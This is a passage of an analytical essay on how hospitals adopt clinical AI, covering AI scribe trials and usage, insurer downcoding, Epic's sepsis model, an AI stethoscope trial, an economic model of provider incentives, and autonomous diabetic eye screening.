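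The American Medical Association put doctors' use of documentation AI at 21% in 2024 and 28% in early 2026, so British family doctors were probably using scribes at a little over half the American rate in mid-2025. This suggests that relief can lead one doctor in seven to use a scribe without any billing gains, but that something else is needed to explain why American doctors are ahead.

Revenue is only one possible explanation for the gap between the American and British rates. The American survey question covers more kinds of AI and more kinds of doctor. NHS England also warned about scribes that didn't meet its rules two months before the British survey, which may have put some doctors off. But the British sample came from an online network for doctors, so it probably leans toward people who like technology, which would make the true British rate lower and the gap wider.

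Control over purchases seems to matter in Britain too. Recalculated from the survey's counts, the share using a scribe was 18% among partners, who own their practices, 14% among salaried doctors, and 5% among locums, who fill in temporarily. Locums see many patients and write many notes, but they rarely choose the software. The share was 5% in the smallest practices, with up to 5,000 patients, and 17% in the largest, with more than 12,500.

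The National University Health System, a public hospital group in Singapore with more than 18,000 staff, wanted an AI scribe enough to build its own. It began looking for one in early 2024 but ruled out commercial vendors because Singapore requires hospitals to keep identifiable health data on accredited local systems. By September it had MediVoice, which combines Amazon's speech recognition with Anthropic's Claude 3.5. *The MediVoice implementation journey* (Sumner, Lim and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people who work for the system, reports that 3,919 people had used the tool by February 2026.

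Few users seem to be doctors. Of the 1,048 users in August 2025, 43% were administrative and support staff, who mainly used it for meeting minutes. Another 30% were nurses, 18% were pharmacists or other health professionals, and 9%, fewer than 100 people, were physicians. Many doctors there type into templates while they talk to the patient, so a scribe saves them little. Nurses often examine the patient first and write afterward, and surgeons' hands are occupied, so both found it more useful. Users also had to copy the text into the medical record by hand, which probably put off busy doctors most.

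When money doesn't determine who gets the tool, it goes to whoever has writing to do. The big American rollouts went mainly to doctors and other clinicians who bill for visits, although nurses also have plenty of paperwork. This fits the revenue view, but the comparison is suggestive at best, because American vendors built their first products around the office visit, which could also explain the pattern.

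### When insurers cut payments

Insurers are now cutting some payments, which is close to an experiment on the revenue motive. According to PHTI, some use algorithms to find doctors who bill for unusually many high-level visits and automatically pay their claims at a lower level, a practice called downcoding. Others compare doctors with peers who have similar patients, or pay less for certain billing add-ons. The hospital association complains that insurers often cut payments without reading the medical record and frequently reverse the cuts when hospitals appeal.

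The insurers have a strong reason to continue the cuts. For PwC's 2027 cost forecast, actuaries at 27 health plans ranked AI-enabled billing as the top cost driver (AJMC (2026)). Actuaries set premiums, so the ranking shows what insurers are planning for, even if it doesn't prove AI's effect on costs. But several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn their cuts after doctors and state regulators objected, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI.

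The effect on adoption depends on the kind of cut. The doctor in the earlier example has 240 visits a month, and a scribe that costs $208 moves 12 of them from level 3 to level 4. Suppose every insurer pays Medicare rates and responds the same way.

| Insurers' response | What the scribe adds per month | After paying for the license |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the claims as billed | $485 | $277 |
| Cut the level 4 fee by 5% for every doctor | $404 | $196 |
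| Pay half of the 12 upgraded visits at level 3 | $243 | $35 |
| Pay all 12 upgraded visits at level 3 | $0 | −$208 |

A general fee cut barely weakens the case for a scribe. If half of the doctor's visits were already at level 4, the cut costs about $814 a month with or without a scribe, and buying one is a way to recover some of that money. PHTI similarly says that across-the-board cuts may hurt hospitals that never bought the tools, which tend to be small, rural and independent. If revenue explains adoption, such cuts could push those hospitals to adopt too.

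Downcoding aimed at the upgraded visits removes the revenue gain itself. If revenue is the main motive, hospitals facing it should drop licenses when their contracts come up for renewal, starting with the doctors who use the scribe least. If relief is the main motive, they would probably keep the licenses and bargain over the price. On the earlier assumption that a scribe prevents a third of burnout resignations, relief is worth about $250 a month per doctor, which covers a $208 license but not one at $300 to $500.

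So far there is no sign of a retreat from AI. In the August 2026 poll of medical practices, managers reported that AI played a role in far more visits than a year earlier, although insurers had been announcing cuts since the previous autumn. But many of those cuts are new, paused or limited to a few insurers, and most hospitals won't yet have renewed a scribe contract under them. A better test will be to compare renewals at hospitals where one insurer dominates and downcodes aggressively with renewals at similar hospitals in states that restrict downcoding.

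## What the trials found, and whether buyers responded

Hospitals know much more about AI scribes now than they did when they bought them. *The Impact of AI Scribes on Streamlining Clinical Documentation* (Sasseville, Yousefi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research in June 2025 and found eight studies, most of them small. In one, the findings on burnout came from nine survey responses and eight interviews. By June 2025, Permanente's doctors had used a scribe in more than 2.5 million visits. The first randomized trials came out five months later. Together with a large comparison study in 2026, they suggest that scribes save clinicians a little time and make them feel noticeably better. Neither the trials nor the comparison study measured whether patients were healthier.

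### Two randomized trials

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at UCLA to three groups. One group got the AI scribe DAX Copilot, made by Microsoft, another got a scribe called Nabla, and the third kept writing notes as usual. The trial ran for two months from November 4, 2024, and its main outcome was the time physicians spent writing each note.

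Nabla users' average time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. But the control group, which had no scribe, also got 18 seconds faster, so Nabla probably saved about 23 seconds per note, or less than eight minutes over 20 visits. Physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits (and DAX in 33.5%), and the averages include the visits without it. If the whole saving came from visits that used Nabla, it was about 78 seconds in each.

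DAX users saved too little time to rule out chance. Nabla's true effect could be anywhere from 2% to 17% less time per note, and DAX's from 9% less to 6% more. Because these ranges overlap, the results don't show that Nabla is the better product.

Physicians in both scribe groups reported less burnout than the control group. On a questionnaire scored from 10 to 50, where higher is better, DAX users gained 2.8 points more than the controls and Nabla users gained 2.7 points more. Lukac and colleagues want larger trials at several centers to confirm this, since burnout was a secondary outcome.

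At the University of Wisconsin's health system, 66 clinicians got Abridge's scribe in random order, in week 1, 7 or 13 of a 24-week trial, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, by Afshar and Baumann, describes the design and results. Vanderbilt and the Cleveland Clinic passed up this kind of trial, but running one didn't stop Wisconsin from adopting the tool.

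The trial had two main outcomes, burnout and professional fulfillment. On a five-point scale, burnout fell by 0.44 points, and the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Fulfillment rose by 0.14 points, which missed the stricter significance threshold the researchers had set because they were testing two outcomes. Clinicians also spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes. After-hours work seemed to fall by half an hour a day, but when the researchers left out the most extreme 3% of observations, the drop shrank to 11 minutes and could have been chance.

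To join the Wisconsin trial, clinicians had to be willing to use the scribe, own an Apple device and see at least 20 patients a week. The median participant used it for 71% of notes, more than twice the rate at UCLA. The results are therefore a better guide to the effects of giving scribes to clinicians who want them than of buying them for everyone.

*Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* lists a third randomized trial, which tested two scribes and had clinicians switch between conditions partway through. Burnout and note time fell again.

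### Sixteen minutes per eight hours of appointments

The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, *JAMA*, April 2026), compared 1,809 clinicians who got a scribe at five academic health systems with 6,772 colleagues who didn't. The researchers measured how each group's time in the record changed and attributed the difference between the two changes to the scribe. Clinicians with a scribe spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the record overall.

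Both figures are per eight hours of scheduled appointments, but other accounts have misreported this. 2 Minute Medicine's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time by 16 minutes* gives the savings as minutes per visit, which can't be right because these clinicians had been spending 161 minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours. At 20 visits, saving 16 minutes per visit would total 320 minutes, about twice that. The correct figure at 20 visits is about 48 seconds per visit.

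Mass General Brigham, which helped lead the study, calls the savings "daily", but that is true only for clinicians with eight hours of appointments a day. Academic doctors often have far fewer. A doctor with 20 scheduled hours a week would save 40 minutes a week, or eight minutes per working day. That adds up to about 31 hours over 46 working weeks, so PHTI's estimate of two hours a year looks much too low.

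| Study | Who got the scribe | Change in time on notes | Change in burnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, randomized, two months | Physicians picked at random from 238 | 9.5% less with Nabla, no clear change with DAX | About 2.8 points better on a 10-to-50 scale |
| Wisconsin, randomized start dates, 24 weeks | 66 willing clinicians | About 22 minutes less per day | 0.44 points lower on a five-point scale |
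| *JAMA*, five health systems, not randomized | 1,809 clinicians, most of whom asked for it | 16 minutes less per eight scheduled hours | Not measured |

Clinicians at four of the five sites in the *JAMA* study chose whether to have a scribe. The method removes lasting differences between those who had one and those who didn't, such as typing speed, but not temporary ones. A doctor might well ask for a scribe in an unusually bad month and then have an easier month anyway. About three-quarters of the comparison clinicians came from a single system, Mass General Brigham, though the results were similar when the researchers left it out.

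Some clinicians saved much more time than the average. Primary care clinicians saved about 27 minutes on documentation, which Rotenstein told TechTarget was "actually a big deal". Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved about as much, but only 32% of those with access used it that often. Surgeons saved seven minutes.

The financial gain was small too. Scribes brought in an extra $167 per clinician per month at Medicare rates, which Rotenstein and colleagues consider a conservative estimate. That is less than the $208 that Sacra estimates Abridge charges. But clinicians with scribes saw about 28 patients a week, roughly half as many as the illustrative doctor with 240 visits a month. If the gain grows in proportion to visits, that doctor would bring in about $330 extra, enough to cover the license. Busy clinics can therefore expect to profit from a scribe, but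 academic departments may not.

Studies from autumn 2026 have done little to change this picture. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarizes a quality improvement study in which the median time on notes fell modestly. The longer notes could take the next clinician more time to read, which would offset some of the time saved. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports that clinicians with a scribe finished their charts up to 39% faster and cut evening work by up to 16.6%. "Up to" probably means that these are the best results for any group. *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (Patient Safety Learning, 2026) summarizes a September study across several hospitals that also found a lighter documentation burden, but the study only compared clinicians before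 and after they got the scribe.

AI scribes saved far more time in simulation than in real clinics. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care clinicians who saw simulated patients cut their documentation time by 69.1%. The equivalent figure in the *JAMA* study is about 10%. Simulated patients don't bring a decade of records or send messages afterward, and in a simulation the clinician uses the scribe every time.

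### Why burnout fell more than the typing

Before the trials, the best-known evidence on burnout came from surveys. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a study of 263 clinicians at six health systems, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, but there was no comparison group. *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* reports that at Emory, the share of clinicians who said documentation had a positive effect on their well-being rose from 1.6% to 32.3%. But only 11% of Emory's 557 pilot users responded, according to Harvard Gazette's *Physicians embrace AI note-taking technology* (2025). The percentages fit a rise from one person to 20 among 62 respondents. People who liked the scribe may have been more willing to fill in the survey.

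Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the *JAMA* study, doubts that the time saved can fully account for the improvement in burnout. Her study didn't measure burnout, but two of its results support her doubt. Clinicians' total time in the record fell by only 3%, which suggests that they spent some of the time saved on notes doing other work in the record, such as handling patients' messages. Evening and weekend work, which researchers have linked to burnout, fell by only three minutes per eight scheduled hours, which could have been chance.

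The UCLA trial supports Mishuris. DAX users saved no measurable time, but their burnout scores improved as much as Nabla users' did. If typing time were the main cause, the DAX group should have improved less.

One possible reason is that writing a note from memory is more tiring than editing a draft. UCLA physicians with scribes reported a lower mental workload, though the result for Nabla was borderline. In Tan (2026), five observers timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians in Singapore. The clinicians made eye contact for 77.1% of the consultation with a scribe and 69.6% without one, and the consultations didn't get shorter. Doctors may like the work better when they can look at the patient more.

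The other possibility is that the scores improved partly because doctors knew whether they had a scribe. Those who got one may have answered the questionnaire more positively because their employer had finally done something about their complaints, and those still waiting may have answered more negatively. If this were only a burst of enthusiasm, we would expect it to fade, but at Wisconsin the effect lasted throughout the trial. Six months is still short compared with a career, and none of these studies counted how many doctors quit, which is what hospitals hoped to prevent.

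*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis from August 2026, pooled the burnout studies. Its predicted range for the effect at a new hospital includes no effect. It also lists as a limitation that the research mostly covers two products, Abridge and DAX Copilot. I still expect a hospital that gives scribes to willing doctors to see less burnout, but it can't assume that it will get Wisconsin's result.

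### Errors that doctors noticed

Physicians in the UCLA trial said they "occasionally" found clinically significant inaccuracies in the drafts. Most were omissions or wrong pronouns. The average rating for inaccuracies was almost the same for both products. The researchers recorded one mild patient safety event.

Those reports cover only the errors that physicians spotted. In the illustrative hospital, early adoption broke even only if doctors caught about seven in eight serious errors, and the trial doesn't show whether UCLA's doctors caught that many.

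The Wisconsin team came closer to measuring this. They used a language model to score 7,966 randomly chosen notes from 1 to 5 on several aspects of quality. The average was 4.44 for accuracy, which covers fabricated statements, and 4.57 for thoroughness, which covers major omissions. Accuracy varied more than any other score, and since no note can score above 5, some must have scored far below the average. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* presents the averages as proof that quality stayed high, but one bad note in a hundred would barely change an average and could easily hurt someone.

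Professional coders also rated, on a ten-point scale, how well notes matched the final diagnosis codes. AI-assisted notes scored 6.87, against 5.94 for notes written by people. A high score shows an insurer that the bill agrees with the note, but not that the note accurately describes the visit, so an AI scribe that recorded a passing remark as a managed illness could still score well.

Because vendors keep updating their scribes, Afshar and Baumann's team checked usage and documentation measures every two weeks and investigated any sudden change. They detected no drift during the trial. Other hospitals could copy these checks cheaply, because they use data the record system already collects. However, the checks would probably miss a small rise in serious errors.

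### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model years before they adopted AI scribes. Epic built the model with data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It scored each patient's risk of sepsis about every 15 minutes, using data such as vital signs, lab results and doctors' orders. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it by 2021.

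That year, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold they tested, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or two-thirds, yet it flagged 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, whereas Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

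An alert is most useful when doctors haven't already acted. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics promptly, or 7% of all sepsis cases. To find them, nurses and doctors would have had to respond to alerts for almost 7,000 hospital stays.

In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model, adopting a more standard definition of when sepsis begins and making the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a model that uses those orders is partly predicting what the doctor thinks. Epic also began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it, which is close to local validation.

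*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, a 2024 study by another Michigan team, examined how much the original model had depended on doctors' suspicions. When the team counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 62% of the time. When they also left out scores from after doctors had started tests or treatment, it did about as well as chance.

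A poor predictor can still be useful if someone acts on it. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to ordinary sepsis care, either alone or with a flag from Epic's early warning system that also notified a pharmacist. Patients with the flag got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital (24.1 days against 22.5). The trial, published in 2022, was small and took place in one emergency department, but it measured patients' outcomes, which no trial of a scribe has done. The pharmacist may have mattered as much as the software. Alerts without that kind of help can add work, as one study of sepsis alerts in the 2026 meta-analysis found.

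Michigan's hospital turned off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, more than a year before the validation study came out, because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the model was raising too many false alarms. So at least one hospital did stop using a popular predictive model, but the study didn't prompt the decision.

### The stethoscope that doctors put away

British researchers tested an AI stethoscope in a large randomized trial before it was widely adopted, whereas most of these tools were adopted first. The device records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical signals. Three algorithms, all with regulatory approval, then check the recording for signs of a weakly pumping heart, an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, and valve disease. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger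 and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 96 general practices to get the stethoscope and training and 109 to carry on as usual. Together, the practices had about 1.5 million registered patients.

After a year, the practices with the stethoscope had diagnosed no more heart failure than the others. The estimated rate was 6% lower, with an uncertainty range from 14% lower to 2% higher.

In August 2025, however, the BBC and the *Guardian* had reported a success based on a conference talk, as the biostatistician Thomas Lumley recounts in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026). They said that patients examined with the device were twice as likely to get a heart failure diagnosis. That figure compared examined patients with similar-looking patients from the other practices, and it covered only about half of those examined because the researchers couldn't link the rest to their records. Doctors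 chose whom to examine, and they may well have picked the patients whose hearts already worried them. The full paper in *The Lancet* repeated this comparison but put the randomized result first.

The trial doesn't rule out that the stethoscope works when doctors use it, because they rarely used it. They recorded 12,725 examinations, fewer than 2 for every 100 registered patients. If the examined patients had an average risk of heart failure, doubling the diagnoses among them would have raised a practice's total by only about 2%.

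Use also fell over the year, and by the end 70% of the practices with the device had stopped using it or rarely used it, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet*. Pillay, in *The algorithm is not enough*, adds that five practices made 34% of the recordings, and one of them made nearly a fifth. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Kelshiker blamed extra steps in the visit and poor links with the record system. Doctors had to type the results into the record themselves.

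A scribe removes typing instead, so Rogers's theory would predict the contrast between the two tools. The stethoscope fell out of use despite having approved algorithms and a national trial, while the scribe spread without either.

### Results that came after the purchases

For the scribe, the sepsis model and computer-aided mammography, the important results came out when the tool was already common.

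| Tool | When it spread | Main results | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-aided mammography | Medicare paid extra from 2001, and about three-quarters of its screening mammograms used it by 2008 | 2007 and 2015: no benefit | Clinics kept using it while Medicare kept paying |
| Epic's sepsis model | Hundreds of hospitals by 2021 | 2021: missed two-thirds of cases | Epic revised it in 2022 |
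| AI scribe | Permanente offered it to 10,000 physicians in late 2023, and 62.6% of Epic hospitals had one in 2025 | November 2025 to April 2026: less burnout, small time savings | Use kept growing |
| AI stethoscope | 96 practices got it in a trial that began in October 2023 | February 2026: no more heart failure found | Most practices had already stopped or nearly stopped |

Scribe trials could have come earlier. The illustrative hospital assumed that a trial would take two years, but UCLA's took two months. The UCLA trial ended on January 3, 2025, 12 days before Vanderbilt turned on scribes for more than 2,400 clinicians, but the paper didn't come out until late November. A hospital that wanted to know how scribes affect time and burnout could have run the same trial and had results before signing a long contract. Two years is more realistic for a trial of harm to patients, because serious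 errors are rare.

The best-documented response to a trial is at Wisconsin, where the health system went from 66 licenses to more than 600, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026). Healthcare Purchasing News' *Trial Finds Ambient AI Notetaking Reduces Healthcare Practitioner Burnout* later put the number of users at about 800. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, which describes how the team planned the trial, explains that the hospital was buying licenses for clinical use whether or not there was a trial. The drop in burnout probably affected how many it bought, but we can't tell what Wisconsin would have done without it.

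Cost savings also favored expansion. The number of Wisconsin clinicians using virtual scribes, who take notes remotely, dropped from 250 to 35, which saved $4.4 million. The trial provides little evidence on whether those clinicians are better off, since only 12 of its 66 participants had used scribes before. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study at one emergency department where physicians spent 4.3 minutes per adult patient in the notes section with an AI scribe, compared with 1.8 minutes with a human one. A hospital that replaces human scribes with AI may save money but take more of its doctors' time.

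No published account of these scribe programs describes a hospital canceling or renegotiating a contract because of a trial. Some may have done so quietly, since hospitals announce new software much more often than they announce giving it up. But the results wouldn't have justified many cancellations. Scribes probably do make doctors feel better, and the trials found nothing definite about harm, so a hospital that bought one to relieve its doctors has little reason to cancel. A hospital that bought one to save hours of typing has more reason to ask for a lower price.

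Unfavorable results are a harder test of whether buyers respond to evidence, and their record is poor, as with mammography software. After the sepsis study, Epic changed the product, but I know of no wave of hospitals that switched it off. The people who did stop using a tool were those it burdened, such as the Michigan staff who got false alarms and the British doctors who tired of typing in the stethoscope's results. An AI scribe that made small, harmful mistakes but saved its users effort probably wouldn't annoy anyone enough to be switched off.

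## Whether support for AI that assists extends to AI that acts

Doctors who use an AI scribe still see the patient, sign the note and collect the fee, which is often larger than before. AI that acts alone could take over work that doctors bill for. A radiologist is still paid when software measures a lung nodule, but not when software reports a normal chest X-ray by itself. Clinicians' enthusiasm for scribes may therefore be a poor guide to how they will respond to autonomous AI, including agents that act without anyone's approval.

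### How a helpful tool starts to cost money

Fooken and colleagues, economists at two Australian universities, built a model of how providers go from supporting AI to opposing it. Their model practice earns a fee for each review, meaning a professional's interpretation and written report. Its gain from using AI on a case is

s(q) = B(q) − θx(q)

where q is the AI's capability. B(q) is what the practice saves because AI does part of the work. x(q) is the number of paid reviews per case that AI replaces, and θ is the practice's margin on a review, which is the fee minus the value of the professional's time.

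AI can help a professional with a report well before it can do the report alone, because the professional can catch its mistakes when it assists, and it has to be more accurate to work without that check. Early improvements in AI therefore mostly add to the professional's savings. Later improvements add little, because AI already helps with most reports, and they replace more and more of the reviews the professional is paid for, so the professional's gain rises at first and then falls.

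In the paper's example, the difficulty of reports follows a bell curve. At q = 0, AI can help with the easier half of reports. It must be one standard deviation better to replace a report than to help with it (δ = 1). Helping with a report saves a quarter of the fee (b = 1/4), the margin on a review is half the fee (θ = 1/2), and each case needs one review, which AI could eventually replace (e = 1). If Φ(q) is the share of a bell curve that lies below q, then B(q) = bΦ(q) and x(q) = eΦ(q − δ). At q = 0, the gain is 1/4 × 0.5 − 1/2 × 0.159, or about 4.6% of the fee.

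The table shows the result for 100 cases, assuming an illustrative fee of $40. The margin on a review is then $20, and AI saves $10 on each report it helps with.

| AI capability (q) | Reports AI can help with | Reports AI can replace | Savings | Margin lost | Practice's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16 | 2 | $159 | $46 | $113 |
| 0 | 50 | 16 | $500 | $317 | $183 |
| 1 | 84 | 50 | $841 | $1,000 | −$159 |

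The gain peaks at about $191, just below q = 0, and falls to zero at q = 0.69, where AI can help with 75 of the 100 reports and replace 38. Beyond that point, each improvement in AI leaves the practice worse off, until it loses $1,000 when AI can do everything. The practice turns from supporting AI to opposing it once AI can replace half as many reports as it can help with, because the saving on a report is half the margin on a review. If AI saved $20 or more on each report, the practice would at least break even after losing every review.

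### Too much AI, then too little

Providers' gains matter because providers influence what insurers pay for. Fooken and colleagues cite research showing that specialties closer to Medicare's fee-advisory committee get higher prices, and that doctors' political spending affects state laws on what other professionals may do. In the model, an insurer chooses the share of cases in which it will pay only for care with AI. Fooken and colleagues call this share adoption, although it's an insurer's decision about payment, not a hospital's decision to buy AI. The insurer weighs providers' gains against the benefit to patients, who bear the cost through taxes and premiums. In their illustration, a dollar for patients counts three-quarters as much as a dollar for providers.

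At q = 0, patients would be best off if the insurer paid for AI in 45% of cases, but it pays in 48% because providers profit and push for more. At q = 2, when AI can replace 84 of 100 reports, patients would be best off with 52%, but the insurer pays for only 40% because providers stand to lose. Over-adoption therefore gives way to under-adoption, and the shortfall grows as AI improves. The economists picked the numbers behind these percentages for illustration, so only the direction is a real prediction.

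An insurer can soften the opposition by paying for AI while still requiring a professional's report. At q = 2, patients would be best off with about 16 reviews per 100 AI cases, but the insurer in the example requires 33. The 17 extra reviews earn the practice about $333 and cost patients about $222 after counting the health benefit of the extra checking. This costs patients less than paying the practice $333 outright, and voters may not notice it. With the extra reviews, the insurer also pays for AI in 43% of cases instead of 40%.

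Real patients might want some of those extra reviews. *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools* (Heath, 2026) describes a survey in which patients were open to doctors using AI for administrative tasks but less enthusiastic about AI that diagnoses or decides insurance claims. In the model, a review's value depends only on its effect on health and its cost, so the model leaves out anything patients would pay for the reassurance of a human reader. The survey doesn't show how much they would pay, because respondents weren't spending their own money.

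Human review can also be worth its cost, as it was in Texas, where clinicians overturned most of the software's non-approvals in Medicare's WISeR pilot. Fooken and colleagues accept this but argue that influence adds reviews beyond those caution justifies. Nobody knows how many reviews caution justifies, so a medical society can defend almost any requirement as a safety measure. The same argument arose earlier over whether a doctor has to supervise nurse anesthetists. One study that Fooken and colleagues cite found no evidence that deaths or complications rose after that requirement was removed.

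### Fees, salaries and buyers

The model assumes that fees stay fixed as AI improves, but they may not. Medicare's 2026 rules included a 2.5% "efficiency adjustment", which lowers payments for most surgery, radiology and pathology, according to the Michigan State Medical Society's *CMS Finalizes 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Rule*. If insurers cut fees because AI saves time, practices keep less of the savings and have reason to oppose AI sooner. But a lower fee also shrinks the margin on each review, so a practice loses less when AI replaces that review. The net effect depends on the size of the cut and which services it affects.

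The model also assumes that providers earn a fee for each review. Doctors in Danish public hospitals earn salaries based on their hours, so a radiologist there doesn't lose a fee when software reads a scan. Under a fixed payment per case, an extra review takes up a professional's time and brings in no revenue, so the model predicts the reverse, that providers push for fewer reviews than patients would choose. American hospitals face this incentive for much of their nursing because Medicare pays them a fixed amount per stay.

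The paper's example assumes that one organization both does the reviews and keeps the savings, which is its least realistic assumption for American hospitals. If the hospital instead keeps all the savings and the radiologists only lose fees, the radiologists start to oppose AI when it can replace about 18 of 100 reports, rather than 38. Their opposition may have less effect, though, because hospitals often buy AI without asking clinicians. Deutsch (2026), in *What AI hesitancy says about healthcare's real priorities*, cites a survey in which 65% of primary care physicians had little or no say in choosing the AI tools for their own practices. Doctors who can't stop the purchase can still decline to use the tool or influence what insurers pay for.

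### An eye exam without an eye doctor

The best real test of the model is software that has diagnosed diabetic eye disease on its own since 2018. The disease damages the retina and can eventually cause blindness, often with no early symptoms, so guidelines recommend a yearly eye exam for people with diabetes. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* cites a study in which only 50–60% of Medicare patients with diabetes had one. In smaller health systems and low-income city populations, the share was 30–40%.

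The software, now called LumineticsCore, analyzes photographs of the retina taken in a primary care clinic and returns a result without a doctor's review. In the trial behind its authorization, with 900 primary care patients, it detected 87.2% of those with more than mild diabetic retinopathy and correctly ruled it out in 90.7% of the others. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* lists three such systems with FDA clearance. LumineticsCore's manufacturer takes on the contractual liability, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls an exceptional arrangement.

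Eye doctors could have opposed AI screening, since the software does part of their job, but their professional society lobbied for a higher fee. Medicare at first left the price to its regional contractors. In 2021 the American Academy of Ophthalmology complained in *Medicare Carrier Underprices New AI Screening Code* that one contractor would pay only $28.42 in Kentucky and $29.45 in Ohio, while others had accepted the academy's recommendation of about $55. By 2023, Medicare had a national payment of $45.75, according to Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*.

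This fits the model, which predicts little opposition when AI mostly reaches patients who would otherwise have gone unexamined. The software may also bring eye doctors more work. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,745 adults with diabetes at Johns Hopkins and found that at-risk patients were more likely to turn up for eye care when the referral came from the software. The academy also noted that its own members could bill for the AI exam, which gave it another reason to want a good price.

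But the exam barely spread. Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, reports on the records of nearly 5 million patients with diabetes at 62 American healthcare organizations. Only 3,440 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, had the AI exam between January 2021, when its billing code was introduced, and the end of 2023. The rate went from 58.0 per 100,000 patients in 2021 to 58.6 in 2023, while the use of older kinds of remote eye imaging nearly tripled. Almost half of those who had the AI exam were Black, compared with about a quarter of those who had other imaging.

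The model can't explain this, because it assumes that providers supply AI care once an insurer pays for it. The exam had approval, a national fee, support from specialists and a manufacturer willing to take responsibility for errors, but clinics mostly didn't use it. The researchers named cost, awareness and integration with existing systems as obstacles. Like the AI stethoscope that British doctors stopped using, the exam adds a step to the visit, and it mostly benefits patients who might otherwise have lost some sight years later.

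These data stop in 2023, and the exam has since become easier to use. According to Retinal Physician's *DR Screening Integrated Into Epic EMR*, the vendor Aeye Health announced that clinicians can order its exam within Epic's EHR and get a result in under a minute. Payment has brought growth, but from almost nothing. By Manatt's count, the number of Medicare patients receiving any service with its own AI billing code rose from 2,582 in 2018 to 104,769 in 2023, though a Mayo Clinic trial may account for some of the increase in 2023.

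### Radiologists and nurses

Radiologists behaved more as the model predicts. In 2020, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the FDA that they supported AI that assists but opposed software that interprets scans without a doctor's confirmation. They objected even to software that only identifies normal scans, which would take away the most fees because most screening exams show nothing wrong. Radiologists had accepted computer-aided mammography, where they still wrote the report and collected the fee.

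The radiologists also had a good safety argument, which was that software may perform differently from one hospital to the next, as Epic's sepsis model later did. Fooken and colleagues don't claim to know the radiologists' motives, and either explanation would account for the letter to the FDA. We could tell the two apart if salaried radiologists accepted software that equally skilled colleagues paid by fee rejected. Danish researchers tested autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays in public hospitals as a way to reduce radiologists' workload, but they used past scans, so the study doesn't show whether Danish radiologists would agree to stop reading such X-rays.

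American hospitals have little financial reason to push for AI that reads scans alone, because Medicare pays for the professional's interpretation and written report. A scan that only software has read generally earns no reading fee. That could change, since Medicare's proposals for 2027, published in July 2026, dealt at length with payment for "Software as a Medical Service", according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS Releases Physician Fee Schedule Rule* (2026). If Medicare begins to pay for more software that works alone, hospitals and radiologists will have opposite interests, and the version of the model that separates buyers from professionals will apply.

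Nurses have objected to AI, which the model doesn't predict because they don't earn fees for reviews. Nurses' unions have held protests across the United States demanding that hospitals slow down AI adoption, mainly over patient safety and staffing levels, according to Deutsch, who runs a company called Bridge. The model would explain their position if it included jobs as well as fees. If software watches patients and the hospital's payment for the stay doesn't change, the hospital saves money by employing fewer nurses. The nurses could also be right about safety, since a nurse at the bedside notices things that nobody enters in the record.

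### What hospitals let agents do

Hospitals have been most willing to give AI the work that nobody bills for separately. In the model's terms, θ is zero for a phone call, a billing code or an insurance form, so every saving is a gain and no profession loses a fee. (The clerks who do this work may lose their jobs, but they don't sit on Medicare's advisory committees.)

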